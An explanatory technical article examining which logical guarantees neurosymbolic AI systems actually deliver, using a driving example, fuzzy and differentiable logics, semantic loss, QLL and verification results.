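# Whether neurosymbolic AI systems deliver the logical guarantees they promise

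## What neurosymbolic systems are and what they promise

Neurosymbolic AI systems produce their output by combining a neural network with explicit rules. The network learns from examples to give each possible answer a numerical score based on raw input, such as an image or a sentence. People write the rules in a formal language, usually some kind of logic, to express what they already know about the task, such as that a driver stops at a red light or that a doctor does not prescribe two drugs that react badly with each other.

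Researchers build neurosymbolic systems partly to train on less data and to get clearer explanations, but the reason that matters most for safety is the hope of a logical guarantee. A neural network on its own assigns some probability to every possible outcome, including forbidden ones. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, count this among the main weaknesses of purely neural models. In logic, by contrast, a conclusion that follows from certain premises follows every time. The difficulty is that in a neurosymbolic system some of the premises come from the network.

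### One image through the system

A small driving example from Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, contains all the parts. The dashboard camera of a self-driving car takes a picture, and two neural networks receive it. One is an object detector, which estimates whether the picture shows a red light and whether it shows a car in front. The other is an action selector, which estimates whether to brake or to accelerate. "Red light", "car in front", "brake" and "accelerate" are the concepts of the system, meaning symbols whose values a network predicts from raw input and on which the rules operate. There are two rules:

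- If there is a red light or a car in front, the car brakes.
- The car accelerates if and only if it does not brake.

In logical notation, these rules become (red light ∨ car in front) → brake, and accelerate ↔ ¬brake. The second rule is common sense, since the car is always either accelerating or braking, and never both.

Suppose that for one picture the networks return 0.6 for "red light", 0.8 for "car in front", 0.7 for "brake" and 0.3 for "accelerate". The next step depends on what the rules are for, which varies a good deal between designs. *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes rules that act as definitions from rules that act as constraints.

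With definitions, the system needs no action selector, because it computes the action from the other concepts. It can first round the scores, treating anything above 0.5 as true. Both detections then count as true and the rule yields "brake". Alternatively, it can keep the probabilities. If the two detections are independent, the probability of braking is then the chance that at least one of them holds, which is 1 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.92. Either way, the action cannot contradict the detections, because the rule produced it from them. A small drawback is that a definition listing only two reasons to brake excludes all others, such as a pedestrian, which the original rule allows.

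When the rules are used as constraints, the action selector makes its own prediction, which is checked against what the detector found. Often this check happens only during training, where a soft relaxation of the rules (a version of the logic that uses continuous values instead of true and false) penalises the networks when their outputs conflict. After training, such a system can still report a red light and accelerate. Derkinderen and colleagues therefore claim a guarantee for definitions but not for constraints of this kind.

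Rules can also stay in place as constraints while the system runs. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a French research workshop in October 2026, distinguishes encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Penalties encourage compliance, but enforcing a rule requires an explicit step that checks, restricts, repairs or rejects each proposal from the network.

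### What it means to satisfy a rule

A logical formula is a statement built from symbols with words such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". Whether it is true depends on the values of its symbols. An assignment gives every symbol a value, and it satisfies the formula if those values make the formula true and violates it otherwise.

The four driving concepts allow sixteen assignments, of which five satisfy both rules. In four of the five, the car brakes and does not accelerate, and these four cover every combination of red light and car in front. In the fifth, the car accelerates, with no red light and no car in front. A car that always brakes can therefore satisfy the rules every time. Satisfying the rules means that the assigned values make the formulas true, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is useful or that the values match what is on the street.

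A network outputs scores, which must be rounded to true or false before they can satisfy or violate a rule. The alternative is to compute the probability that the rules hold. The standard method is weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that satisfy the formula. For the picture above, the action selector gives braking a probability of 0.7 and accelerating 0.3. Braking is always allowed, so it contributes 0.7. Accelerating is allowed only if there is neither a red light nor a car in front, so it contributes 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024. The probability that the rules hold is therefore 0.724.

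*Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) bases its general definition of the field on this kind of sum. For each assignment, a logic function gives a value that depends on whether the formula holds, and a belief function gives the weight that the network attaches to the assignment. The system multiplies the two and adds up the results. The paper fits more than two dozen existing systems into this scheme. The scheme also shows that a guarantee can fail because the beliefs are wrong, even when the logic is faultless.

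### Why sound reasoning gives a conditional guarantee

An inference rule in logic is sound, or truth-preserving, if the conclusion must be true whenever all the premises are. For example, "there is a red light" and "if there is a red light, the car brakes" together imply that the car brakes. Krdzavac and Engel point out in *Neurosymbolic Inference, Reasoning and Proving in Propositional Logic* that soundness is a property of the rule and does not depend on whether the premises are true. If a premise is false, the inference is still valid, but the conclusion may be true or false.

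Suppose fog obscures the camera's view. The light is red, but the detector gives "red light" a score of 0.1, which rounds to "false". It also finds no car in front, and the action selector chooses to accelerate. This assignment satisfies both rules, so a checker (a symbolic program that tests a finished output against the rules) would accept it, and the car would drive through a red light. The logic has not failed, because it only guarantees that the conclusion is right if the premises are right.

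Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue strongly for symbolic methods in *Position*, but the guarantee in their best case depends on what the system perceives. In their example, NeurASP, a network reads the digits of a Sudoku from images and a logic solver completes the grid. The result satisfies the Sudoku rules 100% of the time "given perceived inputs", a figure that doesn't count misread digits. They write that the failure mode moves from reasoning to perception. This shift is still useful, because a designer who knows that the solver cannot break a rule can look for errors in perception. By contrast, SATNet, a network that has to learn the rules from data, solved 98.3% of puzzles of the familiar kind, with 31 to 42 given digits, but 3.2% of puzzles with 17 to 34.

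The same problem arises with text. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes a system for controlling what a language model may add to a store of facts. The paper separates validating an inference from checking its premises, and notes that a well-formed formula may still make an unsupported claim.

Soundness and completeness also apply to methods that certify whole systems. A sound method never certifies anything false, and a complete one certifies everything true. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a method that never issues a certificate is sound and one that always issues a certificate is complete. Achieving both takes a lot of computation. Manginas and colleagues describe this trade-off for neural network verifiers, which try to prove that a property of a network holds for every input in a region. Verifiers that give the exact problem to a solver are sound and complete, but they become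 impractically slow for large networks and camera images. Faster verifiers compute an over-approximation, meaning bounds that are certain to contain every value the network can produce on the region. If the worst value within the bounds is safe, the network is safe on that region. If it is unsafe, the verifier cannot determine whether the danger is real or the bounds are too loose.

### Five claims that share one word

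Much of the disagreement about neurosymbolic guarantees seems to come from people using the word "guarantee" for at least five different claims.

The plainest promise is that the output satisfies the written rules. For the car, this means that the system never reports "red light" and "accelerate" together. Whether the promise holds depends on how the system rounds its scores and whether its last step is a constraint layer, a solver or a checker. A constraint layer is a final network layer built so that every output satisfies the rules, whatever the network before it computes. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents a recent layer of this type. On a benchmark that asks for a path across a 30 × 30 game map, the system produced a valid path every time, while methods that approximate the logic did so less than 7% of the time. On Sudoku it got 66% of the boards right, against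 25% for the strongest competitor able to handle the task. The layer guarantees that the remaining third of the boards also satisfied the written rules, even though they were wrong.

Another claim is that the output satisfies the rules with a stated probability, such as the 0.724 above. This depends on the network's scores being calibrated probabilities, on an exact or at least bounded calculation, and on assumptions about which concepts are independent. For example, treating "brake" and "accelerate" as two separate yes-or-no predictions instead of one choice between two actions changes the result for the same picture from 0.724 to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 0.497.

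Robustness is the claim that the system keeps satisfying the rules when the input changes slightly. Manginas and colleagues call a picture robust if the probability that the rules hold stays above 0.5 for every picture within a chosen distance of it. This claim depends on a neural network verifier that can handle the networks and the logic together. It covers only small changes to particular pictures, so it does not protect against distribution shift, the difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. It also does not rule out consistent mistakes. A detector that misses the same red light in every slightly altered copy of a picture can pass the test, because the rules hold by a wide margin when the system classifies the road as clear.

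Neurosymbolic systems are also claimed to use symbols that mean what their names suggest. But a variable named "red light" may respond to something else. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe driving systems that confuse pedestrians with red lights and still stop correctly, an example of what researchers call a reasoning shortcut. They suspect that people overlook the problem because in ordinary logic programming a symbol means whatever the programmer intended. In a neurosymbolic system, its meaning depends on the training data, the structure of the rules, and above all whether anyone labelled the concepts or only the final actions.

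Finally, someone may claim that the written rules are the ones people intended. The driving rules above do not mention pedestrians, so a system could obey them all and run one over. Marra and colleagues warn that a model may provably satisfy its specification and still not behave as the user wanted. This claim depends on whoever writes the rules and, where a language model turns ordinary sentences into formulas, on the accuracy of that translation. Commercial promises of verified answers also depend on that accuracy.

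A mathematical proof can settle the claims about satisfaction and robustness, and it can settle the probability if one accepts the scores and the assumptions behind them. A proof alone cannot settle the claims about meaning and intention, which depend on whether the formulas match the world and what people want. A proof of satisfaction is still valuable, but it does not establish the other claims, so a buyer or regulator who hears "guaranteed" would benefit from asking which claim the speaker means.

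### How researchers state the promise

The broadest recent statement is *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026), by seventeen researchers from universities and companies who met at a seminar in Dagstuhl, Germany. It describes AI systems along four dimensions: reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning. Assurances are promises that a system will meet given requirements, such as never entering an unsafe state or reaching a target within a set time.

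Chiatti and colleagues rank assurances on a scale with five positions. The weakest is for networks trained without any requirements, which need external validation. The second is relaxed constraints, which encourage a system to follow the rules but don't force it to. The third combines these soft constraints with hard ones, and the fourth is verification after training. The strongest is "verified by design", where the requirement is built into the architecture. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs, ranks high because the proof-checking language Lean checks every proof. Methods that predict missing facts in a database from geometric patterns rank low because training only makes a correct prediction more likely.

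The same researchers acknowledge that verifying neural networks often relies on simplified assumptions or heavy computation, and that the assurance from building a law of physics into an architecture can degrade if the law is the wrong one. They call assurances the most challenging of the four dimensions for software used in industry. They also concede that their treatment is qualitative and that practical use would require formal definitions and concrete metrics.

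The lack of definitions shows in the scale. Chiatti and colleagues place "shield layers", which give zero probability to outputs that may break a rule, in the middle of the scale, but elsewhere they cite CCN+, a layer that also ensures every output complies, as an example of enforcement by design. More importantly, the scale measures only how firmly a system keeps to its written rules, not whether they are the right rules. Chiatti and colleagues discuss the meaning of the symbols mainly under interfacing, so a system could reach the top of the assurances scale even if its "red light" symbol responds to pedestrians.

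Other researchers make narrower promises. Marra and colleagues suggest that where full certification is not feasible, designers can offer probability bounds, certify single components, or limit the guarantee to specified operating conditions. They list the question of when guarantees about components extend to the whole system as an open problem. Belle and Marcus consider neurosymbolic methods the most promising path to trustworthy AI, but reject the idea that these methods are a "magic solution for trustworthiness". One of their reasons is that designers most often combine rules with a network by writing them into the training objective, and knowledge added this way may not hold after training.

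## Turning logical rules into a training loss

Designers can add rules to the training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. The training program computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's parameters, and then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

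True-or-false logic has no useful gradient. Suppose the rule is "if the light is red, brake", the light is red, and the network's score for "brake" is 0.30. The score rounds to false, so the car does not brake and the rule is false. If the score rises to 0.45, the rule is still false, so the gradient is zero and training does not push the score higher. At 0.5 the rule jumps to true, and the gradient is undefined there. A soft relaxation avoids this by replacing "and", "or" and "not" with functions that change gradually with the scores. Researchers have proposed many such functions, and the choice affects both how well a network trains and how strongly a low loss indicates that the rule holds.

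### Degrees of truth

Many soft relaxations come from fuzzy logic, where a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Its basic operation is a version of "and" known as a t-norm. A t-norm gives the same result in any order and any grouping, never falls when one of its inputs rises, and returns the other input unchanged when one input is fully true. Medina Grespan, Gupta and Srikumar (2021), in *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks*, compared the most common t-norms, using these definitions for truth values x and y:

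| | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| not x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| x and y | min(x, y) | max(0, x + y − 1) | xy |
| x or y | max(x, y) | min(1, x + y) | x + y − xy |
| if x then y | max(1 − x, y) | min(1, 1 − x + y) | 1 − x + xy, or the residual version |

The first product version of "if x then y" means "not x, or y". The residual version is fully true when y is at least as true as x, and otherwise equals y/x.

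All the columns match ordinary logic when x and y are exactly 0 or 1, but they can differ for values in between. In the driving example, the scores were 0.6 for "red light", 0.8 for "car in front" and 0.7 for "brake". The braking rule then has a truth value of 0.7 in Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic, 0.724 in the first product version and 0.761 in the residual one. The gradients differ more. In Gödel and Łukasiewicz logic, a small change to "red light" or "car in front" doesn't affect the rule's truth value here, so only "brake" receives a training signal, while in product logic all three scores do.

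A designer can turn a truth value into a loss by subtracting it from 1 or taking its negative logarithm. A set of labelled images can be treated as one long "and" (the first image shows a 7, and the second shows a 3, and so on). Product logic multiplies the scores of these statements, and the negative logarithm of that product is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers.

### DL2 and the semantic loss

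Other losses were designed for machine learning from the start. Marc Fischer and colleagues published one of them, DL2 ("Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics"), in 2019. Its basic statements are comparisons between numbers, and its loss is 0 when a formula is true and positive when it is false. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023), in *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, give its main translation rules:

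- "x ≤ y" becomes max(x − y, 0), the amount by which x exceeds y.
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses.
- "A or B" becomes the product of the two losses, which is zero if either of them is.

DL2 has no operation for "not", so a designer has to move each negation inward to the comparisons, where "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x". One way to express the braking rule is to require that neither "red light" nor "car in front" scores higher than "brake". The loss for the picture is then max(0.6 − 0.7, 0) + max(0.8 − 0.7, 0) = 0.1. Once "brake" reaches 0.8, the loss and its gradient are both zero.

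The semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts from the probability that the rules hold. It is the negative logarithm of the weighted model count:

semantic loss = −log Σ<sub>v</sub> Π<sub>i</sub> P(v<sub>i</sub>)

The sum runs over every assignment v that satisfies the rules. For each concept i, P(v<sub>i</sub>) is the network's score p<sub>i</sub> if v makes the concept true, and 1 − p<sub>i</sub> if v makes it false. For the driving picture, where the choice between braking and accelerating contributes a single factor, the count was 0.724, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.724, or about 0.323. If "brake" rises to 0.8, the count becomes 0.816 and the loss falls to 0.203.

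Lowering "car in front" from 0.8 to 0.7 while leaving "brake" unchanged also reduces the loss, though only to 0.307. A network can therefore reduce its rule loss by detecting fewer cars. The rule does not prevent this by itself, though labels for the detections would counteract it.

The semantic loss depends only on which assignments satisfy a formula, so rewriting a rule in an equivalent form never changes the loss. Fuzzy logic lacks this property. Product logic gives the same 0.724 for the braking rule because each concept appears in it only once. For "brake or not brake", which is always true, product logic gives 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.79, while the weighted model count is 1. However, the semantic loss takes more computation, since each additional concept doubles the number of possible assignments. It also multiplies the concepts' scores, which is correct only if the concepts are independent.

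### Three scores of 0.66

Suppose three drugs are dangerous only when a patient takes all three, so the rule is "not all of A, B and C". If a network scores each drug 0.66, rounding sets all three to true, and the system prescribes all three, which breaks the rule.

In Łukasiewicz logic, "A and B and C" has the value max(0, 0.66 + 0.66 + 0.66 − 2). The sum is −0.02, so the value is 0 and the rule has a truth value of 1. The loss and its gradient are therefore zero, and training leaves the scores unchanged. For n concepts, the loss stays at zero until the average score exceeds (n − 1)/n. This threshold rises with n, so ten drugs could each have a score of 0.9 without any penalty.

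Product logic gives the rule a truth value of 1 − 0.66³, or about 0.71. The resulting loss is positive, and its gradient lowers all three scores, but it would be wrong to conclude from 0.71 that the prescription mostly satisfies the rule. The semantic loss is computed from the same probability and is about 0.34.

Gödel logic gives 1 − 0.66 = 0.34, the only one of the three values below 0.5, and so the only one that rounds to false. This happens because taking a minimum, taking a maximum and subtracting from 1 all commute with rounding at 0.5, as long as no score is exactly 0.5. With the definitions in the table, a Gödel truth value above 0.5 therefore means that the rounded assignment satisfies the rule. However, Gödel logic is hard to train with.

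### Which laws survive

Medina Grespan and colleagues measured how far each relaxation departs from ordinary logic. They took formulas that are true under every assignment, computed their soft truth values, and averaged over all possible scores between 0 and 1. A result of 1 means that the law always holds. For "if A then A" in the first product version, the truth value is 1 − a + a², which averages 5/6, or 0.83. Some of their other results were:

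| Law | Gödel | Łukasiewicz | Product | Product, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P or not P | 0.75 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| P is equivalent to not not P | 0.75 | 1 | 0.70 | 1 |
| De Morgan's laws | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| P is equivalent to "P and P" | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Gödel logic scores 0.75 in the last row even though it always gives "P and P" the same score as P. This happens because its "if" makes even "if P then P" less than fully true whenever P's score is between 0 and 1.

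Łukasiewicz logic does best on these tests but did badly in training. Medina Grespan and colleagues trained one network to read handwritten digits and two others to predict the last digit of the sum and of the product of two images. Only the digit reader received labels. The other two learned from 5,000 unlabelled pairs, using rules that required their answers to agree with the digits. With 1,000 labelled digits, the predictions obeyed these rules on 89.1% of test pairs for the residual product version, 86.4% for Gödel, 79.0% for the first product version and 77.4% for Łukasiewicz. With 25,000 labels, the best version still broke the rules on 7.9% of pairs.

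Even these numbers overstate how well two of the logics work, because each needed a workaround. A long Łukasiewicz "and" is zero unless almost every score is close to 1. An untrained network never produces such scores, so the gradient was close to zero and the network did not learn. The researchers replaced the operation with a sum of the scores. Gödel logic was unstable unless they first trained the network with product logic.

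The conflict between good laws and good gradients is partly unavoidable. In 2020 Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas proved that no way of combining two real numbers can have all of the following properties:

- It is idempotent, so that "A and A" has the same value as A.
- It is associative, so that the grouping in "A and B and C" does not matter.
- It is strictly increasing in each argument, a property they call shadow-lifting.

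Shadow-lifting gives every part of a rule a training signal. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan illustrate the need for it with the pairs (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.2). The first pair is closer to satisfying an "and", but Gödel logic scores both at 0.1, so raising the second number from 0.2 to 1.0 does not change the result.

To see why this is impossible, suppose an operation ∗ has all three properties. Then a ∗ (a ∗ b) = (a ∗ a) ∗ b = a ∗ b. A strictly increasing operation cannot give the same result for two different second inputs when the first input is the same, so a ∗ b must equal b. The same argument from the other side shows that a ∗ b equals a. Any two numbers a and b would then be equal, which is false.

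Every differentiable logic, meaning a logic that turns formulas into losses, has to give something up:

| "And" in | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | yes | yes | no |
| Łukasiewicz | no | yes | no |
| Product | no | yes | yes, for scores above 0 |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes |
| STL | yes | no | yes |

STL here refers to the logic that Varnai and Dimarogonas built for Signal Temporal Logic, a language for requirements that unfold over time. Its "and" gives the most weight to the conditions that are furthest from holding. Giving up idempotence has a practical drawback. In DL2, writing the same condition twice doubles its loss, so a rule's weight depends on how it is phrased.

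### What the proofs about these logics cover

In *Logic of Differentiable Logics*, Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023) call a differentiable logic sound if every formula with the highest truth value is provable in a standard proof system. In a sound logic, a perfect score therefore means that the formula is true. They showed soundness for Gödel logic, product logic and DL2, although the DL2 result covers only formulas without "not" and "if". They could not prove it for Łukasiewicz logic, and STL is not sound. The fuzzy logics are incomplete, because true formulas can score low. In Gödel logic, "it is not the case that 5 ≤ 3" has a truth value of 0.25.

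Soundness in this sense means only that if the DL2 loss is exactly zero, the condition holds for the input in question. A loss of 0.01 implies nothing definite.

In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (February 2026), Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues defined the fuzzy logics, DL2 and STL in a single language inside Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof by computer. For all of these logics except STL in its trainable form, they proved that the operations form a residuated lattice, an algebraic structure in which "and" and "if" are related much as they are in ordinary reasoning. STL's operations form one only in a limiting case, where its "and" becomes a plain minimum and loses shadow-lifting. They also proved shadow-lifting for product logic, DL2 and STL, and gave DL2 its first sound system of proof rules.

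The work exposed mistakes that people had missed when working on paper. The published proof of shadow-lifting for STL covered only one of two cases, and Affeldt and colleagues proved the other. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, the formulas for comparing numbers in fuzzy logic could give values outside the range 0 to 1.

These proofs concern the operations, not the networks trained with them. The proofs do not show that gradient descent will reach a low loss, or that a network with a low loss obeys the rule on new inputs. Affeldt and colleagues also leave to future work whether their versions of the logics, which include comparisons between numbers, agree with true-or-false logic.

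The logics in the proofs also differ from those in use. In the proofs' Gödel and product logics, "not x" is 1 if x is exactly 0, and 0 otherwise. With this definition, the three-drug rule has a truth value of 0 in both logics instead of 0.34 and 0.71, and there is no gradient to improve it. People who train networks therefore tend to use 1 − x, as Medina Grespan and colleagues did. Affeldt and colleagues found that, in variants of this kind, the law connecting "and" with "if" does not always hold.

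### Training against the worst case

Training adds the rule loss to the ordinary prediction loss with a weight, λ, that sets how much the rules count. λ is hard to choose. In their 2023 comparison, Flinkow and colleagues tried fifteen values for each combination of logic and dataset, and found that a poor choice could make a supposedly weak logic outperform a strong one. For German traffic signs, they required the network to be nearly certain about whether a sign belonged to a group such as speed limits. Training with DL2 raised compliance from 50.0% to 77.3% and lowered accuracy from 89.9% to 88.2%.

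One weakness of this approach is that it tests the rule only on the training examples. For safety, a rule usually has to hold for similar inputs as well. Researchers therefore add an inner search to the training objective:

minimise: prediction loss at x + λ · (largest rule loss at any x′ near x)

For images, "near" usually means that no pixel value changes by more than a small amount ε. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025) extends this to any region with a lower and an upper limit for each input, which suits controllers that read physical sensors. Its example is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft that must not advise "clear of conflict" when the distance to an intruder is in the dangerous range, but may advise any of the turns.

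Finding the true worst case is usually too slow, so training relies on an attack called projected gradient descent. It starts from the original image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that increases the rule loss, while staying within the permitted region. The network then trains on the worst image found. The gradient is therefore used both to train the network and to search for violations. If the loss is flat wherever the rule holds, as it is in DL2, the gradient there is zero and can't guide the attack toward a violation.

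The same kind of attack can test the finished network, but a failed attack is weak evidence that the network obeys the rule, because the search may have missed a nearby violation. A proof from a neural network verifier shows that the region contains no violations.

### Quantitative Linear Logic

Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, designed a logic with this search in mind. In Quantitative Linear Logic, or QLL, truth values run from minus infinity to plus infinity. Lower means more true, as with a loss, and 0 is the boundary between true and false. For values a and b, the operations are:

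- not a: −a
- a and b: (1/p) · log(e<sup>pa</sup> + e<sup>pb</sup>)
- a or b: −(1/p) · log(e<sup>−pa</sup> + e<sup>−pb</sup>)
- if a then b: b − a

As the setting p grows, "and" approaches the larger of the two values and "or" approaches the smaller. Flinkow and colleagues prove that, in this limit, a formula is true in ordinary logic exactly when its value is at most 0. The logic also has a second "and" for combining independent statements, which adds their values. The idea of having two kinds of "and" comes from linear logic, which treats statements as resources that a proof cannot freely copy or discard.

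Suppose one condition holds with a value of −1 and another fails with a value of 2. With p = 1, their "and" has a value of about 2.05, and about 95% of the gradient goes to the failing condition and 5% to the other. The share for a satisfied condition shrinks but never reaches zero, so an attack can still follow the gradient towards a violation. In keeping with the theorem of Varnai and Dimarogonas, QLL's "and" is not idempotent. "A and A" exceeds A by (log 2)/p, which is 0.69 for p = 1 and 0.14 for p = 5.

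For finite p, the soft operators match ordinary logic less closely. The soft "and" is never lower than the larger of its inputs, so if it is at most 0, both conditions hold. The soft "or" can fall below both inputs, so it can count as true even when both conditions fail. For example, when p = 1, two conditions that fail narrowly, with values of 0.1, give an "or" of about −0.59.

To compare the logics, Flinkow and colleagues trained small image classifiers five times for each setting, attacked them, and then ran the verifier Marabou on a sample of test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. One rule applied to images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It required the correct digit to keep the highest score under any change of up to 0.2 in each pixel's value, which runs from 0 to 1. The table gives the percentage of test images, with the standard deviation over the five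 runs.

| Training | Survived attack with the training logic | Survived attack with QLL | Verified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Gödel | 94.7 ± 1.6 | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.3 ± 5.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.2 ± 0.4 |
| Product | 94.3 ± 3.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.5 ± 0.6 |
| DL2 | 70.4 ± 34.0 | 23.1 ± 20.3 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 26.4 ± 32.8 |
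| STL | 68.5 ± 34.9 | 8.2 ± 3.4 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 4.0 ± 6.2 |
| QLL | 67.7 ± 4.0 | 67.8 ± 4.0 | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 30.0 ± 28.8 |

The rows for the fuzzy logics show that an attack can greatly overstate robustness. Networks trained with these logics looked almost perfectly robust against an attack that used their own loss, but a better attack broke nearly all of them, and Marabou could not verify a single image. The network trained with QLL did worst on the first test and best on the others, with slightly lower accuracy (96.1%, against 97.6% without the rule). However, its verified rate varied widely between runs, and Marabou ran out of time on almost a third of the images.

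The gap was widest on a rule about categories in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes and shoes. The rule required the correct label for a garment to score higher than every kind of footwear, and vice versa. For QLL, Marabou verified 97.4% of the images with p = 1 (with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points) and 87.2 ± 12.3% with p = 5, compared with 31.0 ± 19.0% for DL2 and 28.4 ± 16.0% for the best version of STL. Marabou left another 36.6% of the images undecided for DL2, so some of the difference may reflect how easy the networks were to verify rather than how often they broke the rule.

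When the rule required only that the score of the correct digit stay above a fixed threshold, QLL only tied with STL, at 93.4 ± 9.4%, though both were far ahead of DL2 at 24.2 ± 10.3%. This rule contains no "and" or "or", so the tie suggests that part of QLL's advantage comes from using a scale without a flat region rather than from the new operations. On photographs of dice, the rule required the network to report exactly one of each pair of opposite faces. QLL reached only 14.7 ± 10.3%, compared with 6.2 ± 6.2% without any rule, and DL2 and the fuzzy logics did slightly worse than no rule.

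Flinkow and colleagues describe their experiments as purely demonstrative, since the networks, datasets and rules are much simpler than real applications would need. They also say they cannot fully explain why QLL works as well as it does. In particular, they have not proven that the rule holds whenever the loss is below some bound. Such a bound would save a lot of computation, since even for these small networks verification took almost nine days in total, while training took less than four.

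## Why trained systems still break rules when they predict

These losses are used only during training. Unless the designer adds a step that enforces the rules, compliance depends on how well the training worked and on how the system turns scores into decisions. It also depends on two simplifications that keep the calculation manageable. Most systems treat the concepts as independent of one another, and many leave out part of the weighted model count.

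### Rules that act only during training

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rules in two ways. A network with a constraint layer outputs the most probable assignment that satisfies the rules, while a network trained with the semantic loss outputs the most probable assignment overall, whether or not it satisfies them.

The influence of the rules on training is limited, because the rule loss competes with the prediction loss. Suppose a group of training pictures plainly shows a red light, but 60% of the labels say "accelerate" because the drivers who supplied them often ran that light. If the network gives braking a probability b on these pictures, the average total loss is

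−0.4 ln b − 0.6 ln(1 − b) − λ ln b

The last term is the semantic loss multiplied by its weight λ. The total loss is lowest when the probability of braking is b = (0.4 + λ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, b is 0.45 and the car accelerates through the red light, even though training has found the exact minimum. The car brakes once λ exceeds 0.2, but no finite weight brings b to 1. Marra and colleagues make this point when they write that penalties "permit trade-offs".

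Training also minimises an average over many pictures, so some pictures can have a high loss even when the average is low. A picture on which the rules are as likely to fail as to hold has a semantic loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. If the average is 0.01, up to about 1.4% of the training pictures could have a loss at least that high. The average sets no definite limit for new pictures, and Kong and colleagues report that purely neural solvers keep violating rules under distribution shift even with more computing time.

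The original experiments with the semantic loss show both how much a rule loss can help and how far it falls short. In *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) chose simple networks and difficult rules. In one task, the network had to mark the shortest path between two points on a 4 × 4 grid with some connections missing, and the rule required the marked connections to form a valid path between them. In the other, the network saw how a person ranked six kinds of sushi and had to predict the person's ranking of four more, and the rule required the output to be a valid ranking.

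| Task and training | Individual labels correct | Whole answer correct | Answer obeys the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path, no rule | 85.9% | 5.6% | 7.0% |
| Path, semantic loss | 83.1% | 28.5% | 69.9% |
| Ranking, no rule | 75.8% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| Ranking, semantic loss | 72.4% | 13.6% | 55.3% |

For the networks trained without the rule, accuracy on individual labels was a poor guide to how often their answers obeyed it. A 4 × 4 grid has 24 connections, so if errors were independent, 86% accuracy on each would give a fully correct answer less than 3% of the time. The semantic loss made valid paths ten times as common and valid rankings twenty times as common, but 30% of the paths and 45% of the rankings still broke the rule. Accuracy on individual labels fell by about three points in both tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop in the path task to the semantic loss working against the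 ordinary label loss. Methods that approximate the logic did far worse on the larger maps used to test CASPER.

Violations are rarer where the rules are easier to learn. *Neuro-Symbolic Hierarchical Intention Anticipation in Human Behavior* (2026) describes a system that predicts what a person intends to do, with rules about which intentions are reachable. Training with a soft rule loss cut violations from 5.00% to 2.01% on the ordinary test set and from 7.65% to 2.20% on a harder one. A filter that blocks unreachable intentions at prediction time removed the remaining violations, bringing both rates to 0.00% without lowering accuracy.

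A low violation rate can also be misleading. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026), one rule was that the network must not read certain rotated digits as a 9. A network trained with the semantic loss obeyed this rule 100% of the time by spreading its probability over all the other digits, but it recognised none of the digits the rule was meant to help it learn.

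### What rounding does to a probability

Suppose training has gone reasonably well, and for a new picture the driving system returns 0.55 for "red light", 0.10 for "car in front", 0.49 for "brake" and 0.51 for "accelerate". The probability that the rules hold, calculated as before, is

0.49 + 0.51 × 0.45 × 0.90 ≈ 0.70

The system then rounds each score. "Red light" becomes true, "car in front" becomes false, and "accelerate" is chosen over "brake" by a small margin. The system therefore predicts that the car will accelerate at a red light, although the rules were more than twice as likely to hold as to fail.

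A simple argument shows when this cannot happen. Let W be the weighted model count, and let q be the probability that the network gives to the rounded assignment as a whole. If the rounded assignment violates the rules, its probability is not part of W, so W is at most 1 − q. It follows that

if W > 1 − q, the rounded assignment satisfies the rules.

The equivalent condition is that the semantic loss stays below −ln(1 − q). In the example, q is 0.55 × 0.90 × 0.51, or about 0.25, so W would have to exceed about 0.75. W is only 0.70, so the condition is not met and gives no assurance.

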